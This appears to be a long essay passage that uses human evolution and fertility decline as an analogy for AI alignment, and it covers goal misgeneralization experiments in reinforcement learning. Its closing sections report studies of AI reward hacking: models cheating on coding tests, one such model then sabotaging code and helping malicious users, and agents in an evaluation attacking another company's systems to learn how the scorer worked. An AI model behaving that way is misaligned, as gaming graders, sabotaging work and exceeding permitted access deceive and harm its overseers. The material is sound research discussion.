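Finally, people may copy each other. Someone whose admired colleagues have one child or none may come to see that as normal, even if she could easily afford three. Imitation could spread the preference for small families from places where children are expensive to places where they aren't. Historians of Europe's fertility decline found that fertility often fell at about the same time in regions that shared a language, even when their economies differed, which suggests that ideas about family size spread through conversation.

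Some of these explanations are compatible. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* separates the origins of low fertility from its spread and its persistence, each of which could have a different cause. Rising costs could have led some groups to have fewer children, others could have imitated them, and modern contraception could have made it easy to keep families small. *Current global status of male reproductive health* adds pollutants that damage fertility as a possible cause, but also says that the decline involves far more than infertility.

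Changes within a single population are especially informative because much of the culture stays the same. Among the Turkana of Kenya, herders with higher socioeconomic status have more surviving children, but city dwellers with higher status have fewer. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes many null or negative results in small-scale societies, particularly among people involved in market economies. In Chile, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that among women past childbearing age, those with higher socioeconomic position had had fewer children. These findings fit the idea that wealth led to more children because of particular conditions, such as the usefulness of child labor to herders, and stopped doing so when those conditions changed.

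### Selection on fertility today

Natural selection continues because people still differ in how many children they have. Physical fertility mattered a great deal when most couples had as many children as they could. Once most couples stop at two, being able to have ten makes little difference, but a couple who want four may have twice as many children as their neighbors. Selection should therefore shift from the ability to have children towards the wish to have them.

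How quickly this could change people depends on how heritable the wish is. The standard formula, known as the breeder's equation, is

$$R = h^2 S$$

where *S* is the difference between the average parent, counting each parent once per child, and the average member of the population. *h*² is the share of variation due to genes whose effects add up, and *R* is the expected change in the next generation. Suppose half the population want three children and have three, while the other half want one and have one. The average wish is 2. Counted once per child, the average parent's wish is (3 × 3 + 1 × 1)/4 = 2.5, so *S* is 0.5. If *h*² is 0.2, the next generation will want 2.1 children on average. An increase of a tenth of a child per generation is fast for evolution, but a change in housing costs or fashion could cancel it within a few years.

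There is little direct evidence that this is happening. A 1999 study of Danish twins by Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen found that genes influence how many children people have, but that the size of this influence differs between the sexes and between generations. The same genes may therefore have different effects in different conditions. Parents can also pass on a preference for large families through upbringing, which would make the preference more common without any genetic change.

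The evidence for age at first birth is stronger. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues reported in 2011 that on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. They used family trees to separate genetic from other influences and concluded that much of the change was genetic. The result shows that selection can alter human reproduction within a few generations, but because this population didn't use modern contraception, it doesn't show that the same is happening in modern cities. In 2010, Sean Byars and colleagues predicted that selection would also slightly lower age at first birth among women in Framingham, Massachusetts. But the average age has risen in most rich countries, because social change has had a far larger effect than any genetic trend.

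Having children earlier can increase a person's number of descendants even if it doesn't increase family size. Suppose women in two family lines average 1.5 daughters each, born when the mother is 25 in one line and 30 in the other. After 150 years, the first line has gone through six generations and grown by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. The second has gone through five and grown by a factor of about 7.6. If the women average only 0.8 daughters, the line with shorter generations shrinks faster. In countries with very low fertility, early motherhood therefore helps a family line mainly when it leads to more children.

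Vining concluded in a 1986 review that environmental rather than genetic change accounted for the vast majority of recent shifts in human traits. This is surely true of family size, because fertility in many countries has halved within two generations, which is much too fast to be the result of selection.

### What a correlation can show about motives

Nettle and Pollet write that men pursue status and resources "in order to convert these into reproductive success". Their data show that men with higher incomes are more likely to have children, but not that men pursue income for that purpose. The same pattern would appear if men wanted money for its own sake and women preferred to marry men who had it.

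Three British men could have the same large salary and two children each for different reasons. The first always wanted a family and took a well-paid job to support one. The second wanted other lawyers to admire him, and had children because his wife wanted them. The third had two children by accident and then worked long hours to pay for them. All three add the same amount to the correlation between income and number of children, so a researcher would need interviews, or a record of the choices the men made when work and family conflicted, to tell their motives apart.

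The childlessness result is slightly more informative. Men trying to have as many children as possible would probably use extra money to support larger families, but British fathers who earned more did not have significantly more children. This counts against the idea that they were all trying to have as many as possible, though it doesn't rule out that some were and that their wives disagreed.

Low fertility can be equally hard to interpret. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* remarks that researchers have assumed people in industrial societies aren't maximizing their fitness, because so many have small families or none. The Swedish data on descendants support that assumption as a claim about outcomes, but they don't show what people wanted. A poor man who never finds a partner may want children as much as anyone, and a couple with one child may have spent years trying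 for a second. It would be a mistake to count people who wanted more children but couldn't have them among those who chose something else over children.

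## Whether humans are misaligned with natural selection

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a test of motives that doesn't depend on counting children. The test is an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that spreads your particular genes as well as those atoms possibly could. Someone who cared only about inclusive fitness would think this one of the best offers she could get, but most people would be horrified.

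Fear of death alone might explain the refusal, so Soares adds a comparison. He would gladly accept a similar offer if the replacement pursued his own considered values instead. But he also expects that such a replacement would soon bring him back to life, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out fear of death. In another of his examples, which doesn't involve dying, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of art and scenery with a mechanism that better serves the purpose the enjoyment once served for fitness, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that partners would find you dull, they will make you just enough more attractive to compensate. You would probably still refuse, and not because you had calculated that you would have fewer descendants.

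Soares accepts that many people want children and love them, but he doubts that these people care whether their children have genomes. He asks whether you would stop loving your children if they exchanged their bodies for silicon ones. He concludes that people can love their children without being fitness maximizers.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book, the philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch describes ants that do something close to accepting the first offer. Each evening, a few workers of the Brazilian species *Forelius pusillus* seal their nest from the outside and then die in the cold, which makes their sisters more likely to survive. The ants presumably have no idea that this helps spread their genes, so behavior can serve fitness without a matching motive. Soares's examples are only about motives. They are good evidence that people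 value things besides fitness, but they don't show how much this reduces the number of descendants people have.

### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, objects that natural selection never optimized humans for fitness in the first place. It selected for particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it did so. His example is a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light ones. Their color depends on a gene with a light and a dark version, and each moth has two copies. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 that have one of each and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. Each of these moths then contributes 100 copies to the next generation:

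| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The light version has a higher fitness because the breeder was selecting for lightness, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. In England, dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. On his view, the target of selection changed from darkness to lightness. A 2013 paper on *concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of this. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection on each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and that this explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution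 without mentioning fitness.

One critic replied that cause and effect run in different directions in the two cases. The breeder chooses a color, which gives moths of that color higher fitness. With the birds, nobody chooses a color. Dark moths spread in sooty cities and light moths spread in clean ones, in both cases because more of them survive to reproduce. Similarly, a Go program that trains against copies of itself may learn a tactic and later drop it when its opponents can counter it, even though the training rewards winning throughout.

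Sotala thinks evolution is less consistent than that. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote to protect themselves. Once the competitors are dead, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favors bacteria that don't make it. The antidote then becomes useless too, and when no bacteria have it, the toxin is useful again. He compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But at every stage, the bacteria that leave more descendants spread, so making the toxin is more like a tactic in Go than like the goal of winning.

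This defense risks being trivial, because if "fit" just means "leaves more descendants", selection favors the fit by definition. Treating fitness as an *expected* number of descendants avoids the problem, because a light moth on a sooty tree has poor prospects even if no bird notices it. We can then compare a person's choices with others that would have given her better reproductive prospects. The human example needs this comparison, but it doesn't need natural selection to have a target the way a breeder does.

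### The same desires with different results

Sotala also argues that people still want what selection led them to want. Sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to keep the baby. Foragers without modern contraception could limit their families by infanticide or neglect. Anthropologists reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia had ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other goals, and that a person who chooses to have none is giving more weight to other desires that selection also produced.

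However, infanticide may have increased fitness. A forager who can carry only one small child might raise more children altogether if she abandons a baby born too soon after the last. And the usual argument is that old desires now affect reproduction differently, which is how a proxy fails. It doesn't depend on modern people having new desires.

In the discussion that followed, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument, that once selection has produced a desire, the desire keeps operating even if it stops serving fitness. He rejected a stronger version, that human behavior has become almost unrecognizable compared with what selection favored. He noted that most people still want children and that modern readers can still understand what motivates the characters in Homer. The continuing desire for children is good evidence against the strong version. The Homer example shows only that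 human desires have been fairly stable, which doesn't mean they still lead to as many descendants as they could.

### Does natural selection maximize anything?

Okasha's book examines what he calls agential thinking. *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the University of Bristol's summary of the book, describes this as thinking of an organism as an agent whose traits are strategies for reaching a goal, such as survival or reproduction. According to Birch's review, Okasha thinks this is often justified for organisms, because their adaptations seem to contribute to one overall purpose. He doesn't think it is justified for natural selection, which is not an agent and reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions.

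Birch thinks that an agent needs flexible behavior as well as unity of purpose. Organisms have both, whereas a watch has only unity of purpose, and nobody treats it as an agent. A bird that could feed its young or fly away faces something like a choice, and inclusive fitness provides a standard for judging it. We can therefore state the human example without attributing a goal to natural selection. Biologists successfully predict a good deal of animal behavior by assuming that animals act as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. If they assumed the same of rich people with contraception, they would badly overestimate how many children those people have.

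The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the assumption a mathematical foundation. His project, Formal Darwinism, connects a description of genetic change with an economist's description of rational choice. The first part is a version of the Price equation, which in simplified form is

$$\Delta\bar{p} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, p)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *p* is how much of a gene an individual carries, *w* is the number of offspring that individual has, and a bar indicates an average. Suppose half a population carries the gene (*p* = 1) and has three offspring each, while the other half lacks it (*p* = 0) and has one each. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

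The second part is a set of options and a quantity to maximize, which is inclusive fitness if individuals affect each other's reproduction. Grafen proves that every individual is choosing the best option if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. The proof assumes, among other things, that there are no mutations and that all individuals face the same environment.

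Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, argues that this doesn't show that selection leads populations to such a state or keeps them there. His counterexample works like the gene for sickle-cell anemia. People with one copy of that gene are resistant to malaria, people with two have the anemia, and people with none have neither the resistance nor the anemia. If everyone had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best available trait, and both of Grafen's conditions would hold. But on average, a quarter of the next generation would have two copies and a quarter would have none.

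A population can also settle in a state that doesn't maximize fitness. Suppose people with one copy of a gene have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two 0.2. The gene's frequency then settles at one in nine. Only about 20% of babies are born with a single copy, and selection won't change this unless a new mutation appears. Grafen acknowledges such cases but still expects "something close to fitness maximization" in general. Birch recommends looking for the conditions under which selection does maximize fitness, then checking whether they held when a particular trait evolved.

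If Birch is right, low fitness isn't enough to show that a person has the wrong goals. A child with sickle-cell anemia has low fitness because of the genes she inherited, not because of anything she wants. The human example has to rely on people who could have had more descendants but chose something else.

It can even be unclear which choice serves fitness. Birch's review discusses Robson's example of animals that choose between two options. Option A gives one or nine offspring, and a single coin toss decides for every animal that chose it, as a mild or harsh winter might. Option B gives one or eight, with a separate toss for each animal. An animal that wanted offspring would choose A, which gives five on average instead of 4.5. But in a large population, animals with a gene for choosing B multiply by about 4.5 in every generation. Those with a gene for choosing A multiply by nine in good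 years and one in bad years, so they typically grow by a factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation. After ten generations, the gene for B will typically have grown about 58 times as much.

Birch calls this a conflict of interest between the gene and the animal. So a person who tried to have as many children as possible could still be pursuing the wrong goal by the standard of natural selection. But few of the choices that lead to small families today look like attempts to avoid this kind of shared risk.

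### Does a large population count as success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues, against Soares, that humans' alignment with natural selection should be judged by their reproductive success, not by whether they think about fitness. He measures success roughly by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence had seriously misaligned humans with selection, he argues, they would have stopped reproducing and died out, and we might also expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had done so. He adds that some people do seem to want descendants for their own sake, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines. If other motives stopped leading people to reproduce, genes for this one would spread.

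The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because perhaps no other species ever became intelligent enough to build cities. In that case, we can't tell how many would have survived becoming that intelligent. Cannell also acknowledges that we couldn't be discussing this if our ancestors had died out.

The main reply to Cannell is that selection favors genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whether or not the population grows. Commenters described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone in the species, carriers included. For example, suppose an individual needs one offspring to replace itself. When the gene is rare, noncarriers have 1.2 offspring and carriers 1.32. When nearly everyone has it, noncarriers have 0.6 and carriers 0.66. Carriers always have 10% more offspring than noncarriers, so the gene takes over, and the population then shrinks by about a third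 in every generation. A gene that slightly harmed its carriers but helped everyone in the species would disappear, even though the species would be better off with it.

Another commenter objected that relative frequency is a strange measure of success, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score as long as all ten survivors had it. Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter to his argument, because humans have succeeded by any reasonable one. He also argues that selection acts on groups and species as well as on genes, so populations with such genes tend to lose out to others. His critics reply that selection among genes within a species is much stronger than selection among species. They add that extinction is a failure only by human standards, since preventing it isn't a goal of selection. They also object to picking an impressive result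 and then calling it the objective, because any process would count as aligned by that method.

Natural selection's objective may depend on how a species reproduces. *Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?* suggests that relative fitness is the target only in sexual species, where genes compete for a share of a common pool. Humans reproduce sexually, so this suggestion doesn't support using Cannell's measure for them.

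If fitness is relative, the human species can't have a fitness score, because shares of a gene pool always add up to 100%. If every couple had four children instead of two, the population would grow much faster, but no gene would increase its share. Ranking species requires some other measure. One commenter proposed total body mass, by which cattle do better than humans, but that is because people breed them for food, not because cattle want descendants. A large population is therefore weak evidence about whether its members' goals match what selection favored.

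### Wanting children like oneself

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, argues that people are closer to wanting fitness than Soares suggests. It distinguishes two meanings of "gene": a stretch of DNA, and a unit of heredity that passes a trait from parent to child. Animals could easily fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, but they don't, and human red blood cells even lose their nuclei. The post infers that selection favors the spread of heritable traits rather than of DNA molecules. Most people want there to be many future people like them, so on this account they do want to spread their genes, and humans are "somewhat" aligned.

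The distinction weakens one of Soares's examples. If silicon children inherited their parents' traits and passed them on, loving them would not be evidence of indifference to genes in this sense. But wanting there to be people like oneself is different from wanting one's own traits to become more common than other people's. Most of what makes future people resemble me is common to nearly all humans, so my neighbor's baby would satisfy the first wish almost as well as mine, while natural selection acts only on the traits that differ between people. The distinction also doesn't make Soares's first offer more attractive, since most people would still refuse to die to spread their traits.

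The post's author also speculates that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because people with other interests built the industrial economy that supports billions. One commenter objected that nobody could measure this. The author conceded that this was the post's most speculative argument, but replied that selection could easily have made people keener on babies and didn't, so the extra keenness probably had drawbacks. This reply is plausible for ancestral conditions, and it fits the economic models in which an appetite for food leads to more offspring than a desire for offspring alone. It doesn't show that the same balance of desires is best for fitness now.

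### Four measures

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures of alignment. Each measure supports some claims and not others:

| Measure | Claim that survives | Claim that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Many people want children for their own sake | People generally try to maximize fitness |
| Number of children, compared with the most a person could have raised | People do much better than chance | People do as well as they could |
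| Population size | Humans are extremely numerous for a great ape | Their numbers show that their goals match fitness |
| Long-run survival | Human desires haven't led to extinction so far | The outcome is already known |

The second measure is the closest to what selection acts on, though a full version would also count help to relatives. On a scale from random behavior (0) to the best possible (1), a woman who has two children but could have raised six scores one third, since someone who acted at random would soon die and have none. Whether that counts as "aligned" depends on the definition. The commenter who questioned the industrial argument similarly wrote that humans are "doing way better than chance but way worse than the optimum".

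The maximum number of children a person could raise is usually hard to estimate, because it depends on money, health and help from relatives. Sperm donation is easier to judge. A healthy man who wanted to maximize his fitness would be eager to donate, because he could have several more children with little effort and without having to raise them, but few men try.

Long-run survival is the hardest measure to apply. Fertility is now very low in many countries, but some of Cannell's commenters expect groups that have large families to replace those that don't. Others think culture changes too quickly for this, since children from large families can adopt the habits of the society around them. If the first commenters are right, selection may change human desires to match fitness better, but that wouldn't mean people today are already aligned with it.

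## What trained agents pursue when goal and proxy come apart

In experiments on artificial agents, researchers choose the base objective or the rules of survival, so they can measure how well each agent does. This avoids the difficulty of estimating how many children a person could have raised. Researchers can also change the environment to see what the agent does next.

### Inherited likes and dislikes

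Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population of animals living on a grid among food, predators and hiding places. Each animal had two small neural networks. The action network controlled its movement, and the evaluation network rated how good its situation was. The animal inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during its life. Learning made a move more likely in similar situations if the rating rose afterward, and less likely if the rating fell. The evaluation network therefore worked like a set of inborn likes and dislikes. The program did not score the animals' fitness. An animal that found enough food could reproduce, with some mutation, and one that starved or met a predator died.

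*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) reports that populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest before dying out. Those that could only learn came close, and those that could only evolve did much worse. In early generations, the genes behind a liking for being near food hardly varied, because animals needed that liking to learn to approach food. Later, animals approached food from birth, and the genes for the liking began to vary. The likely reason is that an animal born with this reflex ate well whether or not it liked being near food, so selection no longer preserved the liking.

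The original paper reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials for each type of population, stopping every trial after 2,000 steps:

| Population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
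| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The two learning populations and the evolving one ranked in the same order as in the original. But evolution added only 6% to the survival of animals that could learn, and on its own it did slightly worse than random movement. It may have needed more than 2,000 steps to have much effect. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo measured survival, not what the animals came to like, so their result doesn't confirm the change from a liking to a reflex.

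Ackley and Littman had also made it easy to evolve a good goal. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the evaluation network received the animal's health and energy as inputs, the same two quantities that determined which animals died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents only a raw code for the state of the world. In one of their worlds, the code is four binary digits, and each action flips one. A state with two 1s adds a point of fitness, a state with three or four subtracts one, and the others have no effect. An agent has to inherit some evaluation of these states, because it can't learn what is good for it without a standard to learn by.

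In some of these worlds, agents evolved evaluations that tracked fitness fairly well. These evaluations were also systematically distorted, often in ways that improved behavior, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. So an agent that valued each state exactly by its contribution to fitness could lose to one whose values were slightly off.

A badly chosen reward can also make learning work against selection. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let simulated agents decide when to mate and used energy as the reward for learning. The agents lost interest in mating. Adding a reward for mating itself solved the problem. The proxy failed without any change in the environment, presumably because learning made the agents better at getting energy than at anything else.

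### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function natural selection would favor. They fixed a measure of fitness, built a learner, and tried thousands of reward functions to see which one gave the learner the highest fitness. If rewarding fitness itself had worked best, there would have been no reason to expect selection to produce proxies in this kind of learner.

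In the first grid world, food is always available in one corner and water in another. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and it gets hungry again one step after eating. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average. The locations of food and water change between lives, so the agent has to find them by trial and error during each life of 75,000 steps.

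Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. The best of them was this:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because when it was too large, agents kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

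The best reward therefore differed from fitness because the learner was limited. An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that going to the water, which brings no reward, will later allow it to eat, while an agent whose reward drops when it is thirsty gets a signal as soon as it drinks. Singh and colleagues note that their learning method eventually finds the best behavior for whatever reward it receives, so with unlimited time a reward equal to fitness should have worked too. The experiment tests the economists' argument about learning from too few children on a learner whose fitness the researchers could count.

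The second world had two boxes. A closed box normally contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open, even if it was empty. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness at the time. When the food appeared, they already knew how the boxes worked, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

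By the end of its life, such an agent had more fitness than one with the "right" goal, though an observer who saw only the first half might conclude that its goal was wrong. But Singh and colleagues found the best rewards by trying every function on a list, which natural selection can't do. Their results show which reward selection would favor if it arose, not that evolution would find it. The rewards were also best only for the worlds in which the researchers tested them. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, an agent with the winning reward from the first world would keep making useless trips to the water.

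### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a failure of this kind in a neural network. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was somewhere else.

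The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Like the maze agent that goes to red objects instead of doors, it kept its skill but used it to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often in the tests, and a larger share of such levels helped more. Training on thousands of different levels had not been enough, because the coin was in the same position in all of them. The agent also had to train on levels where running right and getting the coin required different behavior.

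An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident, so the results need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. If both played a similar number of levels, chance can't explain the difference, but the trained agent may have been better at avoiding monsters, and a character that survives longer passes more coins. They also show the trained agent with a coin behind it, jumping against the right-hand wall.

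Their paper mainly promotes their company's proprietary algorithm, which is supposed to solve the problem. The algorithm uses unrewarded examples from the new levels to form two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and a person chooses between them. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. They describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing margins over the baseline rather than success rates. The agent still didn't get the coin in 28% of levels, so "solving" is too strong a word.

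Langosco and colleagues ran other tests with the same structure:

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | The agent went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | The agent usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

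The second test is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered. The first test is stronger evidence, and it also shows that a little variety in training isn't always enough. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a small area near the corner, the agent still used location as a guide. It stopped only when the area was quite large.

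The third test is the closest to the human case. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but they were scarce in training, so an agent that went after every key did well. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that fetched a key for a door that no longer existed, did something similar, though only in a minority of runs.

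### Changing their own environment

People built much of the environment in which their old desires now serve reproduction badly. Something similar happens to an agent in an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into the agent while it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields are worth no points, so once all the monsters are gone, the agent should collect only apples.

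The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games, in which some monsters almost always remained until the end, and then had it play for 200 steps. The agent often used its shields to destroy every monster, which left it in conditions it had rarely met in training. It kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. It didn't ignore apples altogether, which suggests that it had learned something between "collect shields when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". An agent trained on 100-step games had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

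The short-game agent had enough information to get this right, since in training it had gained points for apples and never for shields. But in games that short, preferring shields barely lowered its score, so training did little to correct the preference.

Researchers designed most of these environments to produce the failure, so the experiments don't show how common it is. One case in Shah and colleagues' paper involved an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept losing points. It could observe its losses as they happened, and it steered around obstacles as well as before. Turning its view upside down made it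 get stuck instead. Losing the skill altogether lowered the score less, since an agent that does nothing scores about 0 and the agent that followed the wrong partner scored well below that.

### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Moving 2% of the coins helped, but a few exceptions in training may not always be enough to teach the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. Ordinary training maximizes an agent's average score. If the proxy fails only in rare situations, pursuing it lowers that average very little, and since training never finds the perfect policy, it may stop at one that pursues the proxy.

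Suppose the coin is at the end in 990 of 1,000 levels and elsewhere in ten. An agent that always runs right and never gets the moved coins averages 0.99 coins per level, while one that looks for the coin averages 1. Training that gets within 1% of the best possible score could produce either. The alternative is to judge an agent by its regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. For a policy π and a level ℓ, with *V* for the expected score and *V*\* for the best possible one, the two criteria are

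$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[V(\pi,\ell)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi}\ \max_{\ell}\ \big[V^*(\ell) - V(\pi,\ell)\big]$$

By the second criterion, the agent that runs right has a regret of 1 on its worst level, compared with 0 for the agent that looks for the coin. Making exceptions rarer doesn't change these numbers. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In experiments on grids, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, though they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret.

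The second criterion still depends on the available levels. If the designers' program can't generate a level with the coin in a new place, both agents have zero regret and neither criterion can distinguish them. Natural selection is closer to the first criterion, since fitness is roughly an average over the situations organisms encounter.

### Language models: the task or the score?

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. Gopher asked for the right number of values when a new expression had one or three unknowns. When the expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it still asked what 6 was before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. It's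 at least as plausible that Gopher had no such goal and was continuing the pattern in its examples, which all began with a question.

Developers now train language models by reinforcement on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. It then gets full reward for the wrong behavior, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent failed to get it when conditions changed. If the coding model is pursuing the score, the fault lies only with the grader, which is an outer alignment problem. If it has learned some other goal that happens to involve cheating, there is also an inner alignment problem.

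*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and try to sabotage code, although training had rewarded none of this.

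A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain that behavior, because sabotage didn't raise the score, and a desire to do the task doesn't explain it either. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. The graders rewarded the same tricks equally in both cases, yet the model behaved differently in new situations, so knowing what training rewarded wasn't enough to predict its later behavior. The study does not show how often models would discover such tricks unaided, since the researchers supplied information about them and chose tasks where they worked.

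Researchers can test whether a model is pursuing the task or the score by making the two conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with coding problems whose tests contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must break the instructions. Leading models often passed, but how often depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. This is hard to explain if a model has a fixed desire for either the score or the task. A model may have learned both dispositions, with the prompt affecting which one prevails.

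In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on agents that had attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. This finding fits three different motives. The agents may have wanted a high score, they may have wanted to do the task but been unsure what counted as success, or they may have come to seek out information about scorers because it was useful in training, as keys were in the maze.

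### Heuristics that look like a goal

When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, we know that it doesn't reliably pursue coins, but not what it pursues instead. It might be going right or looking for the wall that had always stood next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

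The agent in the same test was trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them, yet the actor ran past the wall. Someone who took the critic's estimates as the system's stored objective would therefore have predicted its moves wrongly, because the critic doesn't choose them.

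Even a complete account of where the agent goes would not show how it chooses its actions. Like the maze agent, it has a mesa-objective only if it plans. It could instead be following a few rules, such as "jump if there is a gap ahead", "wait if a monster is close" and "otherwise go right", which in ordinary levels would produce the same behavior as planning.

Competent behavior doesn't require a complex agent. In their version of Ackley and Littman's world, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested agents controlled by neural networks and agents controlled by a list of just two adjustable rules. Each rule applied when a weighted sum of what the agent sensed was high enough. When agents both learned and evolved, populations using the rules lasted 1,277 steps on average, about 200 more than those using neural networks. Someone watching the rule-based agents eat, climb trees and avoid predators could easily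 have thought they were planning.

Langosco and colleagues do have a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

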